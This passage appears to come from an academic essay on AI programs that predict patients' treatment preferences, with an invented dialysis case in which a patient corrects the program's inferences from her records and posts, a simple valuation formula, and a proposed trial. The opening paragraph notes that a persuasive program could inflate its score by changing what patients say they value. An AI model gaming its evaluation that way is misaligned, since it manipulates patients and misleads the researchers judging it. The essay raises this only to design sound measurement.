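The result depends on how researchers measure the men's values. If they use the same survey answers that the program used, a program that simply follows those answers will score perfectly even if the answers misrepresent what the men value. Someone else should therefore ask the men about their values separately, using a different method. They should ask both before and after the men see any recommendation, because a persuasive program could also raise its score by changing what the men say they value.

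### Suggestions that the patient can correct

Records and posts could still suggest questions to ask patients. Funer and Hempeler describe how a P4 might show people its predictions, which they could accept or change while planning their care. Di Palma and colleagues hold that a predicted preference should lead to a question when the patient can speak. An invented case shows how such a design might work.

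Ruth is 74 and her kidneys are failing. She can have dialysis at the hospital three days a week, or care that controls her symptoms without dialysis. The program first asks an open question about what matters to her, so that its guesses don't shape her answer. Ruth replies that she wants to stay in her own house and see her grandson finish school. With her permission, the program then searches her health record and the posts she has downloaded. Like Marchegiani's retriever, it shows her the original passage and its date, and asks her about each inference.

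| What the data contain | Question | Ruth's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Five missed hospital appointments in 2025 | Do you find hospital visits hard to bear? | Corrects it: the bus route closed, and she doesn't mind the hospital |
| "Wants everything done", written in 2021 and pasted into 14 later notes | Is this still what you want? | Corrects it: she said it before a hip operation, and would stop dialysis if she had to move into a nursing home |
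| Three years of posts about her garden | Would losing time at home affect your choice? | Confirms it |
| A "like" for a church's page | Does your faith affect which treatments you would accept? | Rejects it: she follows the choir |

Her first answer could change the recommendation. Suppose people like Ruth live for 36 months on average with dialysis and 24 months without it. On dialysis she would have four ordinary days a week and three treatment days. If a treatment day is worth a fraction *w* of an ordinary day to her, dialysis gives her the equivalent of

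36 × (4 + 3w) / 7 ordinary months.

A program might infer from the missed appointments that Ruth hates the hospital, and so set *w* at 0.1. Dialysis would then be worth about 22 months, less than the 24 she would have without it, and the program would advise against it. Ruth says that with a lift to the hospital and a book to read, a treatment day would be about half as good as a day at home. That makes dialysis worth about 28 months, so the advice changes. Her doctor can tell her that dialysis is the better choice if *w* is above about 0.22, so if she is unsure whether a treatment day is worth half a day at home or a third, the recommendation is the same either way.

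In this design, a language model finds the passages and writes the questions, but an open formula does the weighing. Basu's results support this division of labor, since a doctor can't tell from a language model's explanation how much a value actually counted. With the formula, the doctor can enter a different answer and see how the result changes. The formula is too simple to make the decision, because it leaves out pain, complications and Ruth's wish to see her grandson finish school. If he has two and a half years of school left, she might accept many bad days to see him finish. The doctor still has to discuss these things with her.

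Now suppose Ruth does start dialysis, and a year later an infection leaves her too confused to decide whether to continue. Her son Daniel has to speak for her. He first sees Ruth's own answers, including her wish to stop if she could no longer live at home. He can then confirm, correct or reject each inference she never reviewed, such as those from more recent notes, or say that he doesn't know. Without that last option, he might feel he had to guess.

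Daniel's corrections can be wrong too. If he can't bear to lose his mother, he may reject an accurate inference that she was growing tired of treatment. The five surrogates in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* who would not use predictions said they decided by the patient's best interests, not by what the patient would have chosen. The program should therefore keep the original passage beside Daniel's answer and record which answers came from Ruth and which from him. It is uncertain whether the questions would help him judge what she valued. *Clarifying values*, a 2013 review of exercises that help people work out what matters to them, called for more evidence on whether such exercises help surrogates.

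The suggestions could also do harm while Ruth is well. A tired patient may agree with any plausible statement about herself, and some inferences may concern things she never wanted her doctor to see. A trial could test whether the benefits justify these risks. Researchers would randomly assign patients either to answer only open questions or to answer them and then review suggestions drawn from their records and posts. A separate interviewer would later judge how well each patient's choice fitted her values. If the suggestions didn't improve the fit, hospitals could ask the questions without using patients' posts.
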